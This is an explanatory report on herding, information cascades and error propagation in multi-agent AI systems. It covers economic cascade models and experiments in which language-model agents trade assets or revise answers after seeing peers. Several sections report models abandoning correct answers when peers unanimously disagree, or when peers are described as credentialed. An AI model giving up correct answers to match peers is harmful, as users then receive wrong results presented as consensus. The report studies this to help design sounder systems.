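# Herding and error propagation in multi-agent systems

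## What coordination, herding and error propagation mean

Herding and error propagation are two ways a group can come to share a mistake. In herding, agents shift from what they would have chosen alone towards what others have chosen. In error propagation, one agent's mistake enters other agents' inputs and then appears in their outputs. Economists began formally modelling herding among people in the early 1990s. Both problems now also concern people who build multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs split up a task, read one another's work and produce a joint result.

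For example, five agents might review a software supply contract for a company that refuses any notice period longer than 60 days. The main text lets the buyer cancel on 30 days' notice, but an appendix overrides this and requires 180 days. The right verdict is therefore "do not sign yet", but an agent that overlooks the appendix will call the contract safe.

### What an agent reads before it acts

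A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and produces text in response. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it a task and tools, such as a search function or a way to open files. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

The loop works like this. The model reads what it has in front of it and picks an action, say opening page 12 of the contract. The tool returns the page. The surrounding software adds both the action and the result to a running record, and the model reads the longer record before it picks its next action. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the step as

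$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the agent's history at step $t$, $\alpha_t$ is the action, $o_t$ is what came back, and $\oplus$ means "append". When the history outgrows the length that the model can take in, the software cuts it.

The model's context is everything it reads at one step: its instructions, tool descriptions, any documents it has fetched, and the messages so far. The agent has only this context and what it learned in training to work from, so a reviewer that has not opened the appendix knows only about the 30 days.

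One agent's output becomes another's input when the software copies it, often only as a summary, into the other agent's context. Anthropic describes sub-agents that may work through tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. This saves room in the lead agent's context but removes much of what the lead agent would need to catch a mistake. For example, if a reviewer reports that the buyer can leave on 30 days' notice, the lead agent can't tell from that report that the reviewer stopped reading at page 40.

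Economists call the evidence an agent gets from its own reading of the contract a private signal, which the other agents cannot see directly. They call what it learns from the others' choices, such as a count of "safe" verdicts, a social signal. A message can carry more than a choice. A reviewer who quotes the appendix word for word turns a private signal into evidence that everyone can check.

### Four things that "high coordination" can mean

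*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities" and adds that without interdependence there is nothing to coordinate. In the contract review, the agent that estimates the cost of leaving needs the notice period from the agent that reads the termination terms. If all five agents are allowed to edit the same draft, they also share a resource and need some rule for taking turns.

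Here coordination means how much the agents' actions depend on one another. This definition is too broad to support a claim like "high coordination causes herding", because a system can be highly coordinated in at least four ways, which need not occur together.

Multi-agent systems differ in how much the agents see of one another, which may be nothing, bare verdicts, verdicts with reasons, or complete working notes. They also differ in how much weight agents give to what they see. An agent can read four opposing verdicts and keep its own, or it can abandon its own at the first sign of disagreement. Timing varies too. Agents may all act at once in rounds, act when a message arrives, or work at their own pace. Finally, systems differ in whether anyone checks the work against the contract before the group relies on it.

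Several of these are settings a designer can specify. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) propose a specification that lists the agents, who may message whom, who has authority over which decisions, the timing, the rule for combining outputs, the stopping rule, and what happens when an agent fails to answer or keeps disagreeing. They point out that two systems with identical message routes can still differ in who gets to decide.

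That list has no separate entry for weight, or how much an agent trusts another agent's message. The specification describes only each agent's inputs and outputs, while weight comes from the model and its instructions. So a designer can control quite exactly what an agent receives, but much less exactly how the agent uses it. Herding depends on both, because an agent follows other agents' verdicts only if it receives them and gives them weight.

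### The four common arrangements

Kim and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by topology, meaning which agents may send messages to which others. Their four types differ in whether they have an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks and collects the results, and whether the other agents can message each other.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | The contract review | Where one reviewer's mistake can go |
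|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent sends its output to a collector; agents never hear from each other | Five separate reviews | Into the combined result only |
| Centralised | The orchestrator and each worker | A lead agent assigns sections and merges the findings | To the lead agent, and through it to the other workers |
| Decentralised | Every agent and every other agent | Five peers compare verdicts over several rounds | Straight to all four peers |
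| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each worker, plus some pairs of workers | A lead agent assigns sections, and some reviewers also consult each other | By either path |

Five independent reviewers need five one-way message routes to the collector. Five peers who all read each other need 5 × 4 = 20, and ten peers need 90.

Systems described as "independent" can have collectors that do very different jobs. In the version that Kim and colleagues define, the collector only joins the outputs together, without a vote or comparison. Other designers let the agents vote. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes running the same task several times and combining the answers, such as when several reviewers with different instructions look for security holes in the same code. If five contract reviews are only joined together, the reader has to sort out any disagreement, whereas a vote settles it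 but may pick the wrong answer.

Having an orchestrator does not guarantee that findings will be checked either. The orchestrator may reread the contract before accepting a finding, or it may rely on the summary alone. Kim and colleagues treat three choices as separate: whether the orchestrator can overrule workers, how it combines their results and when it stops.

Many working systems also contain a chain, which does not fit neatly into the table. Each model call in a chain processes the output of the one before, an arrangement Anthropic calls prompt chaining. For example, one call extracts the terms, the next estimates the cost, and a third writes the advice. The developer can put a programmed test between two steps. Without one, the cost estimate will use a wrong notice period from the first step, and the agent writing the advice may never see the original clause.

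### Why a group can beat its members

Despite these risks, people use groups of agents for two reasons. One is division of labour, since five agents can read five sections at once. The other is statistical, and it applies even when all five do the same job.

Suppose that $n$ agents each answer a yes-or-no question, that $n$ is odd, and that each is right with probability $p$. They don't communicate, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right is

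$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ agents are right, and the sum runs over every $k$ large enough to win. If each agent is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 78% of the time with three agents, about 84% with five and about 92% with eleven. Accuracy rises, even though no agent gets better at reading contracts, because the agents make mistakes at different times and the others usually outvote them.

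The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, now called Condorcet's jury theorem, in 1785. Extra voters help because they are more likely to correct a wrong verdict than to overturn a right one. If two agents join a group of eleven, they can change the outcome only if the vote was six to five. In that case, the existing verdict is right with probability $p$. The newcomers correct a wrong verdict with probability $(1-p)p^2$ and overturn a right one with probability $p(1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.7$, these probabilities are about 15% and 6%. As more pairs join, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty.

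By the same argument, majority voting reduces accuracy when $p$ is below one half. Eleven agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority about 25% of the time, so a single agent would be better. An appendix that most reviewers overlook is one such case.

This all depends on the agents' errors being independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, learning that one agent got it wrong doesn't change the chance that another did too. If all eleven always succeed and fail together, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one agent, and the other ten use compute without improving accuracy. Weaker correlation between errors usually reduces the gain from adding agents. Agents can lose their independence by communicating, but they can also lack it before they exchange any messages.

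### Three routes to the same mistake

Suppose that all five reviewers call the contract safe. There are three quite different ways this could have happened.

The reviewers may have copied a choice. One reviewer found the appendix and was about to object, but it set aside the right evidence and went along with three colleagues who had already voted "safe". *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes this pattern as "everyone doing what everyone else is doing", even when a person's private information favors a different choice. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. Each agent responds to the others' choices, and its response becomes part of what the next agents respond to.

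*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) notes that "herding" has several meanings in economics. There, a herd forms when everyone acts alike from some point on, and an information cascade occurs when the best choice for an agent, or several agents in a row, no longer depends on their private signals. A herd in the paper's sense can be healthy. If every reviewer can see the evidence that the others found, and evidence keeps coming in, they will end up agreeing on the right answer. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of herding as this report uses the term, which depends on whether a reviewer would have voted differently alone.

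The reviewers may instead have built on a faulty message. One agent summarised the termination terms as "30 days". A second used that figure to calculate the cost of leaving, and a third found the cost acceptable and recommended signing. The second and third agents did not give up their own views to join a majority, because neither had looked at the notice period. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe that an agent can reject, revise or adopt misleading information, and that quite different histories of adoption and correction can end in the same final answer.

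In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count an agent as having adopted a false claim when its output asserts the claim or its conclusion would not hold without it. The cost estimate may depend on the 30-day figure without mentioning it, so a search for "30 days" would miss the error. An agent that quotes the figure to refute it has not adopted it.

An agent can also mistake repetitions of its own error for independent support. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how neighbouring agents receive a false claim in their contexts, treat it as evidence and repeat it in what they write, which makes it seem more credible. The agent that first wrote "30 days" may then find the figure in three other agents' notes and take it as confirmed, although all three got it from that agent.

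The third possibility is that the reviewers had the same flaw from the start. Perhaps all five received a scan without the appendix, or run on the same model, which tends to skim the back pages. Cutting every message route between them would change nothing, because none of them copied the error from another. Yu and colleagues separate these cases in their experiments. Under "common exposure", all the agents that share an input receive the same error, while under "localized exposure" the error enters at a single agent.

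From outside, the three look identical: five verdicts, all "safe". A reader who takes them for five separate confirmations is looking at a false consensus. Xie and colleagues use the term more strictly, for an error that has locked in. They take the probability $s_i(t)$ that agent $i$ has adopted the false claim at round $t$ and average it over the group:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(t)$$

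The group has reached false consensus when $S(t)$ rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds. With a threshold of 0.7, five reviewers whose probabilities average 0.8 would qualify if the average stayed above 0.7 for that many rounds, but not if it fell below 0.7 in the next round.

Each route needs a different remedy. Hiding the early verdicts until everyone has voted prevents copying, but it does not help with a cost estimate that needs the notice period as an input. In that case, it helps to trace the figure back to the clause. If the scan lacks the appendix, even a careful trace finds only the 30 days in the main text, so someone has to get the complete document. The routes can also combine. For example, a missing page might mislead one reviewer, whose summary misleads a second, and their matching verdicts then persuade a third.

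### The opposite failure

A group can also fail by never reaching a lasting agreement. Suppose the five reviewers choose their own sections, and all of them notice at once that nobody is covering the appendix. All five move to it, which leaves nobody reading the liability terms, so all five move back. Each reacts sensibly to what it last saw, but the group oscillates because they all react at the same time and to outdated information. Reviewers can also collide, as when two of them keep rewriting the same clause and undoing each other's changes.

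These reviewers need a rule for who moves, or an agent with the authority to assign the sections. More communication may not solve the problem, since they already see each other well enough. A stopping rule, such as a limit on the number of rounds, doesn't determine who moves and could end the review while all five are in the appendix.

Still, a group that can never change its answer is no better off, because someone has to be able to reopen the question if the first three verdicts were wrong. Self-correction is a group's later movement back towards the answer its members would reach independently. It depends on agents responding when something looks wrong. The five reviewers who kept swapping sections were also doing this, but all at the same time.

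## How copying earlier choices can lock a group into a wrong answer

Copying can lead a group to a wrong answer even when every member reasons well and wants the right one. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch (1992) showed how this happens in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, using a model small enough to work through by hand. Banerjee reached a similar result the same year with a different model. In this process, called rational herding, each agent copies only when the earlier choices are stronger evidence than its own information, so a herd can form without panic or a wish to fit in.

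### The model, step by step

Suppose the contract reviewers vote one after another on whether the contract is safe to sign. At the outset, "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely. Each reviewer reads the contract alone and forms a private signal, a leaning toward one answer that is correct with probability $p$. Given the correct answer, the reviewers' signals are independent. Reviewers see all the earlier votes but none of the reasons, and they care only about voting correctly. A reviewer whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

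In this example, $p = 0.7$. Reviewer 1 has only its own signal, so it votes the way that signal points. Anyone who sees the vote can infer the signal.

Reviewer 2 therefore has two signals, its own and reviewer 1's. If they match, it votes the same way. If they conflict, they cancel out, because they are equally reliable, and reviewer 2 tosses a coin. After two votes there are three possibilities:

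- Both votes are right, with probability $0.7 \times (0.7 + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{2}) = 0.595$.
- Both are wrong, with probability $0.3 \times (0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{2}) = 0.195$.
- The votes are split, with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.21$.

Now suppose that both voted "safe" but reviewer 3 leans towards "unsafe". Reviewer 3 doesn't know the truth, but it can calculate how likely the two votes are to be right, given its own contrary signal:

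$$\frac{0.595 \times 0.3}{0.595 \times 0.3 + 0.195 \times 0.7} \approx 0.567$$

"Safe" is still the better bet, so reviewer 3 votes "safe". It would have done the same with a signal in favour, so reviewer 4 learns nothing from that vote. Reviewer 4 therefore has the same two informative votes and one signal of its own, and it reaches the same conclusion, as does every later reviewer. This is an information cascade, and it leads them all to the wrong answer if the contract is unsafe.

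If reviewers 1 and 2 vote differently, their signals must have differed. The two votes cancel, so reviewer 3 is in the same position reviewer 1 was in. The process repeats in pairs until one side leads by two votes.

| Votes cast | Right cascade | Wrong cascade | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 74.6% | 24.5% | 0.9% |
| No limit | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0% |

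The last row comes from adding up the chances over all the pairs. For any accuracy $p$, Bikhchandani and colleagues give the long-run chance of a right cascade as

$$P(\text{right cascade}) = \frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

This formula does not include the number of reviewers, so at $p = 0.7$ even a queue of a million locks into the wrong answer 24.7% of the time. If 101 equally accurate reviewers vote without seeing one another's votes, the majority is wrong less than 0.01% of the time. Even with three independent voters, the majority is wrong only 22% of the time, which is better than the queue.

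### Why the group stops learning

Together, the million reviewers have more than enough evidence to settle the question, but their votes reveal almost none of it. A vote reveals a reviewer's signal only if a different signal would have changed the vote. Once the cascade begins, reviewers vote for the leading answer regardless of their own signals, so additional votes add no information and confidence in that answer stays at 75.3%.

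If reviewers could see one another's signals as well as their votes, the evidence would keep accumulating and late reviewers would almost certainly be right. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when only the votes are visible, the group always achieves less than half of the possible gain in accuracy. At $p = 0.7$ it achieves about 18%, with accuracy rising from 70% to 75.3% instead of approaching 100%.

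No reviewer has made a mistake here. Reviewer 3 improves its own chances of being right by copying, but later reviewers lose the information that an independent vote would have given them. Economists call this an information externality.

It follows that some stubbornness helps the group. Suppose that reviewers with evenly balanced evidence always vote with their own signal instead of tossing a coin. Two matching votes then reveal two matching signals. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, solve the model for any probability $\beta$ that such a reviewer follows its own signal:

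$$P(\text{wrong cascade}) = \frac{(1-p)(1-\beta p)}{1-2\beta p(1-p)}$$

The result is 24.7% with the coin toss ($\beta = 1/2$) and 15.5% with $\beta = 1$, so it depends heavily on a rule that applies only to ties. Even 15.5% is far worse than what 101 independent voters achieve.

### Which assumptions matter

In this model, cascades form only when choices are too coarse to show small differences in belief. If each reviewer had to state a probability, such as "62% likely to be safe", every private signal would shift the number a little. Later reviewers could then infer the signal from the number, and no cascade would form.

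Adding a few more options is not enough, though, and can make things worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a version in which the truth is 0 or 1 and agents lose the square of their distance from it. At $p = 0.7$, an agent that can choose only 0 or 1 follows its signal and expects to lose 0.3. If it can also choose ½, it does so whatever its signal, because it then loses only 0.25. Its choice reveals nothing about its signal, so every later agent faces the same decision and also chooses ½. Giving a review panel an "unsure" button could have the same effect.

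Banerjee's model shows that a group can settle on a wrong answer even when its options are unlimited. Agents look for one exact point between 0 and 1, and a near miss earns nothing. Some agents have no signal, and the rest have one that is either exactly right or pure noise, but they can't tell which. A point that someone has already chosen has a real chance of being correct, while a point slightly to one side has almost none. Agents therefore copy a choice exactly or not at all, which can lead the group to a wrong point.

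Whether a wrong herd can last also depends on how strong private signals can be. In the worked example, a signal can shift the odds by at most 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. Two matching votes shift them by 0.595 to 0.195, or about 3.1 to 1, so no single reviewer's evidence can outweigh them. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (2000) that a wrong herd can't last forever when private signals have no such upper limit, because an agent eventually arrives with evidence strong enough to overturn it.

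The cascade model describes groups in which everyone has only weak hints. A reviewer that has read the appendix with the 180-day notice period is much more than 70% sure, and a rational agent in that position would vote against two colleagues who disagreed, or against ten in a cascade. If an agent has read a clause in full and still drops it because others disagree, the model doesn't explain why.

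The model also fixes the order in which agents act, and the result depends heavily on that order. Two "unsafe" signals followed by two "safe" ones can produce a unanimous "unsafe", and reversing the order can make it a unanimous "safe". Letting the best-informed agent go first can even make the group less accurate. If reviewer 1 is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%, every later reviewer does better to copy reviewer 1 than to follow a conflicting signal of their own. The whole group then relies on one signal and is right 71% of the time instead of 75.3%. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and Bikhchandani and colleagues note that some courts still do something similar. Collecting first answers in secret removes the order altogether.

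In the basic model, a popularity count can start a cascade just as well as the full list of votes, because only the size of the lead matters.

### Why a cascade breaks easily

A cascade rests on very little evidence, even when many reviewers agree. Suppose a thousand reviewers have voted "safe" in a row, and someone then publishes one new piece of evidence for "unsafe" that is only as strong as a single reviewer's signal. Confidence in "safe" falls from 75.3% to 56.7%. If the next reviewer's private signal also points to "unsafe", its confidence in "safe" falls to about 36%, and it votes "unsafe". Votes now depend on private signals again, so the group resumes learning.

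New evidence can overturn a thousand votes as easily as two, because the other 998 added no evidence, but only if the reviewers understand this. A reviewer that treated the votes as a thousand separate readings of the contract would dismiss the new evidence as outweighed. The consensus in the model is fragile because the model assumes careful reasoners, and a group that double-counts could stay wrong for much longer.

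Even a suspicion that the facts have changed is enough to make careful reasoners stop copying earlier choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a case in which, after 100 agents have acted, there is a 10% chance that the right answer is redrawn at random. Half of those draws would leave the answer the same, so the chance of a change is only 5%. The next agent nevertheless goes back to using its own signal, and the group switches to the other choice a little over 9% of the time. Right cascades are as easy to break as wrong ones, so this fragility causes needless reversals as well as corrections.

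### What people do in the laboratory

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory with two urns. One held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held the reverse. The experimenters secretly chose an urn at random. In each round, six participants took turns privately drawing a ball from it, which indicated the correct urn two times in three, and then announcing a guess to everyone. Participants earned money for a correct guess.

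Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early evidence was lopsided enough for one to begin. In those rounds people followed the earlier guesses over their own draw, as the theory predicts, but not every time. Goeree and colleagues report that participants in this experiment went against a cascade more than 25% of the time when their own draw contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time when their draw agreed with it.

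Six people are too few to show whether a cascade lasts, so Goeree and colleagues repeated the experiment with sequences of 20 and 40 students. A draw indicated the correct urn either five or six times in nine, and students earned $1.00 for a correct guess and $0.10 for a wrong one. Cascades formed in all 322 sequences but lasted unbroken to the end in only 25. In the rest, a cascade broke at least once, and in many, cascades re-formed and broke again.

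In 84% of the breaks, the person who broke the cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right in more than 21% of cases, while a right cascade gave way to a wrong one in less than 6%. The paper explains this with a model in which people make errors, but less often when the error would cost them more. Going against a cascade costs little in expected winnings if your own ball contradicts it, and considerably more if your ball agrees with it. Later players can therefore treat a break as a sign of contrary evidence, and in this version of the model, beliefs eventually converge on the truth.

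The basic model predicts permanent lock-in, which is too pessimistic for people whose draws are weak evidence. They trust their own draw slightly more than they should, so their choices keep revealing information. The prediction may be more accurate when draws are more reliable. In one extra session, where a draw was right three times in four, 28 of 30 sequences had a cascade that never broke. More reliable draws make a wrong cascade less likely to start, but they also make people less willing to leave any cascade.

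### Language models in a trading experiment

In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) found that AI agents herded less than people do. Haoyang Liu, discussing the study at a conference, called herding by generative AI a "widely shared concern".

Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009. Participants trade an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the current price, all earlier trades and a private signal, white for good news and blue for bad, that is right 70% of the time. In each round, every trader says what it would do on a white signal and what it would do on a blue one, and the computer then picks one trader to act. This makes cascades easy to spot, because a trader that would buy on either colour is ignoring its signal.

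The language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro took the traders' places. Each played four sessions of eight rounds under each of three pricing rules. When the price fully reflects earlier trades, herding is never profitable, because the price already includes the crowd's information. When the price moves too slowly, following the crowd can be profitable. When the price stays at 50, the game is essentially the basic cascade model, and a trader should follow the crowd once one side leads by two trades. Hansen and Lee had no results from professionals for the fixed-price rule.

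The table gives shares of all decisions. The breakdown of the professionals' herding comes from slides on the same study by Hansen and Lee (2026).

| Pricing rule | Behaviour | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adjustment | Bought on white, sold on blue | 45.7% | 61.0% |
| | Followed the crowd on either colour | 4.9% | 0% |
| | Opposed the crowd on either colour | 8.9% | 9.4% |
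| Slow adjustment | Bought on white, sold on blue | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| | Followed the crowd on either colour | 6.2% | 0% |
| | Opposed the crowd on either colour | 2.4% | 0% |
| Fixed price | Bought on white, sold on blue | No data | 99.7% |
| | Followed the crowd on either colour | No data | 0% |

The models never herded under either rule that allows a comparison, while the professionals followed the crowd in about one decision in twenty. This modest difference is direct evidence against any general claim that AI agents herd more than people, and it comes from an experiment very similar to the one economists designed to produce herding. The two groups differed much more in how often they declined to trade or made choices that fit no simple pattern of following a signal.

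Hansen and Lee call it "rational" to buy on white and sell on blue, but under two of the three rules this was often a mistake. Herding would have been more profitable in 38% of the models' decisions with the fixed price and 37% with the slow price, and the models did not herd in any of these cases.

The models' written explanations suggest why. In one round with the slow price, the earlier trades were four purchases, one sale and one pass, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that the asset was worth 70 on a white signal and 30 on a blue one, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. Those values reflect only the signal's 70% accuracy. An agent that also considered the earlier trades would have valued the asset at 96 on white and 83 on blue, and would have bought either way. Ignoring the earlier trades also explains why some models traded against the crowd when the price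 adjusted fully. Once the price rose above 70, they thought the asset was overpriced whatever their signal.

The models avoided herding because they mostly neglected the social signal, not because they weighed it and found it too weak to follow. This neglect has a benefit for the group. When traders act on their own signals, an observer could recover nearly all of the private evidence from their actions, much as with Condorcet's independent voters.

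This result is limited to four models, which newer systems have since overtaken, and four short sessions per rule, although there was still no herding under the slow price when Hansen and Lee extended the sessions to twenty rounds. The agents also saw only anonymous trades and a price. No colleague told them they were wrong or offered an argument, and the instructions stated the signal's accuracy, which reduced the problem to arithmetic. An agent that doesn't herd under these conditions might still defer to others in a conversation.

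The models followed the crowd much more often when the researchers told them when herding was optimal. They did so in 47% of decisions under the slow price, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to about 15 units of the experiment's currency. A firm that tunes its trading agents for profit could therefore end up with ones that herd, even if the underlying models do not.

Changing the colours also affected the models' decisions, although in theory it should make no difference. With green for good news and red for bad, the models behaved much as before. When the researchers swapped the two colours, Llama 3 began to follow the crowd in some rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought on bad news and sold on good news in every decision, so all its agents made the same mistake without copying anyone.

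## Why language models give up correct answers when their peers disagree

Hansen and Lee's trading agents mostly ignored what other traders did. But when language models read that other agents answered the same question differently, they often drop their own answer, even when it was right and the others offered no argument.

In most experiments on this behavior, an agent first answers a question alone. The researchers then add a line such as "Agent A thinks the answer is C" to its context and ask again. They usually write the peers' answers themselves, so they know what the agent saw and whether the peers were right.

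### When an agent switches

*Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) measured how an agent's confidence affects its response to a peer. The agents ran mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and answered multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks (standard test sets), three on facts and three on opinions and social situations.

A language model gives each possible next token a score, which software converts into a probability. Cho and colleagues define an agent's confidence in option $r$ as

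$$P(r \mid C) = \frac{e^{z_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{z_{r'}}}$$

where $C$ is the context, $z_r$ is the score for that option's letter and the sum runs over all the options. Self-confidence is the probability that the agent gave its own first answer. "Perceived confidence" in the peer is the probability that the agent gave the peer's answer before it heard from the peer. That name is a little misleading, because the peer never says how sure it is. The measure captures how plausible the agent already found the peer's answer.

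The researchers used these probabilities to control how persuasive a single peer would be. The flip rate, the share of questions on which the agent changed its answer, averaged 0.48 when the peer gave the agent's second choice, 0.33 when it gave a randomly drawn answer, and 0.29 when it gave the agent's last choice. When the peer repeated the agent's own answer, the flip rate was 0.03.

It was reasonable for agents to change their answer most often when they had little confidence in it and found the peer's answer plausible. But they also changed their answer in 29% of cases after one peer named the option they had thought least likely, which is harder to defend.

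The flip rate varied widely across question sets. With the most persuasive peer, it was 0.09 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that the agent answered with 93% accuracy on its own. It was 0.51 on MMLU-Pro, a much harder exam, and 0.69 on a set of opinion questions.

Accuracy on the factual questions fell only from 0.49 to 0.45 with the most persuasive peer, even though agents changed their answers many times. Agents were often wrong to begin with, so many of the changes corrected a mistake or replaced one wrong answer with another.

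How the disagreement was presented also mattered. On factual questions, agents flipped more often when peers gave reasons (0.30) than when peers gave only answers (0.21 to 0.22). They also flipped more often when the prompt listed the disagreeing peers first, although the order adds no evidence.

Cho and colleagues then combined the factors that increased herding. Five agents answered 500 MMLU-Pro questions on which the model was unsure, and each then saw the other four answers. The flip rate was 0.63 when the peers were described as having graduate degrees, gave reasons, and were ordered with the disagreeing ones first, compared with 0.36 under the opposite settings.

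Group accuracy was also higher in the high-herding condition, at 0.29 against 0.18 for a baseline with random presentation. This is weak evidence that herding helps, because a group was scored as correct only if all five agents agreed on the right answer, which rewards agreement. The reasons also gave agents evidence they could use. Groups whose agents wrote out their reasoning but never saw one another's responses scored 0.23. They were unanimous on only 28% of questions, but about four in five of their unanimous answers were right, compared with just over half for the high-herding groups.

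Telling agents how to behave had almost no effect. The flip rate on MMLU-Pro was 0.55 with the instruction "Please be agreeable", with "Please be stubborn" and with neither.

### Whether the switch helps

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured harmful revisions, in which an agent abandons a right answer, and beneficial ones, in which it replaces a wrong answer with the right one. Four fairly small open-weight models (models anyone can download) answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions and then saw answers from six simulated peers. In a mixed panel, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the unanimous panels, all six gave the right answer or all six gave the same wrong answer.

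Models changed 15.6% of their initially right answers to wrong ones when the panel was mixed, and 62.9% when it was unanimously wrong. They corrected 32.7% of their initially wrong answers when the panel was mixed, and 51.5% when it was unanimously right. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

Part of this gap comes from the choice of baseline, a mixed panel in which the right answer already has the most votes. That helps agents that started right keep their answers and agents that started wrong correct theirs. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers to a unanimous wrong panel and corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers after a unanimous right one, yet the increase over the baseline was 91 points for harmful revisions and only 43 for beneficial ones. Gemma-2-9B seldom followed either kind of panel, giving up 18.4% of its right answers and correcting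 5.0% of its wrong ones. Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons for their answers. The results are stronger evidence that unanimous peers can move a model in either direction than that wrong peers have a special advantage.

Some revisions had nothing to do with the peers' answers. When all six peers said they were unsure, the agents still changed 25.3% of their answers.

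Unanimous wrong peers also swayed agents that were already wrong, which switched to the panel's wrong answer 56.8% of the time. This can change the result of a later vote, because a right answer with only a few supporters can beat scattered wrong answers but may lose to a shared one.

Agents may switch because they treat their peers' answers as evidence. Psychologists call this informational conformity and distinguish it from normative conformity, in which people go along with others to fit in. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found signs of both in language models. Five of the six models tested followed their peers more often when the prompt said the peers had additional information. Four followed them more often when the ballot was named than when it was anonymous, even though a name is not evidence of which answer is right.

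### The trade-off between resisting and listening

Peers can't mislead an agent that never changes its answer, but they can't correct it either. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) therefore scores each model on both resistance and receptivity. Resistance is the share of its right answers that the model keeps when all its peers give the same wrong answer. Receptivity is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when all its peers give the right one.

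In a test of 23 open-weight models, four peers who all gave the same wrong answer led models to abandon 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They abandoned 54.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, where models must recall a fact without answer options. Between 84% and 89% of the abandoned answers changed to the one the peers gave, so the models weren't simply switching at random.

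Lucky guesses inflate these figures, because a model has little reason to defend a guess. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at correct answers that models had already kept when one peer was wrong. Models still gave up 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA when four peers were wrong.

Among these models, which ranged from 14 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were no more resistant to peer disagreement than smaller ones. Knowledge of the subject mattered much more than size. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, models conformed less where they were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.92. Peers who expressed great certainty overturned 18.6% of right answers on MMLU, fewer than peers who simply stated their answer.

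Adding one peer with the right answer (an ally) to an otherwise wrong group reduced conformity on MMLU to 15.3%. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found no such benefit on average across twelve models, which conformed 13.3% of the time without an ally and 14.1% with one. Some of the models with 14 billion parameters or fewer conformed more with an ally, while the largest conformed slightly less. The psychologist Solomon Asch found a much bigger effect in people in 1951, when a single ally cut conformity from 32% to 5.5%.

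Hussain and Nielbo then tried five prompting methods that demanded an immediate answer. All five lowered Receptivity on MMLU. Reflection, the strongest published method, raised Resistance by 7.9 points but lowered Receptivity by 15.3. They wrote another method to avoid this trade-off, telling models to judge the question on its merits and to switch only for a reason they could name. It raised Resistance by 4.9 points and lowered Receptivity by 10.7.

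Whether such a prompt is worthwhile depends on how often the peers are right. Suppose an agent is right with probability $a$ on its own, and a unanimous panel is right with probability $q$, whatever the agent answered. If the agent changes its answer only when the panel disagrees, its accuracy changes by

$$q(1-a)C - (1-q)\,a\,(1-R)$$

where $R$ is Resistance and $C$ is Receptivity. The first term counts corrections and the second counts right answers lost. The models' average scores on MMLU were $R = 0.749$ and $C = 0.596$. An agent with these scores and $a = 0.75$ would improve to about 87% with a panel that is right 90% of the time, but to only 84% if it also used Reflection. With a panel that is right 30% of the time, its accuracy would drop to 66%, or 69% with Reflection. In practice, peers tend to be wrong on the same hard questions as the agent, so they correct fewer mistakes than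 this calculation suggests.

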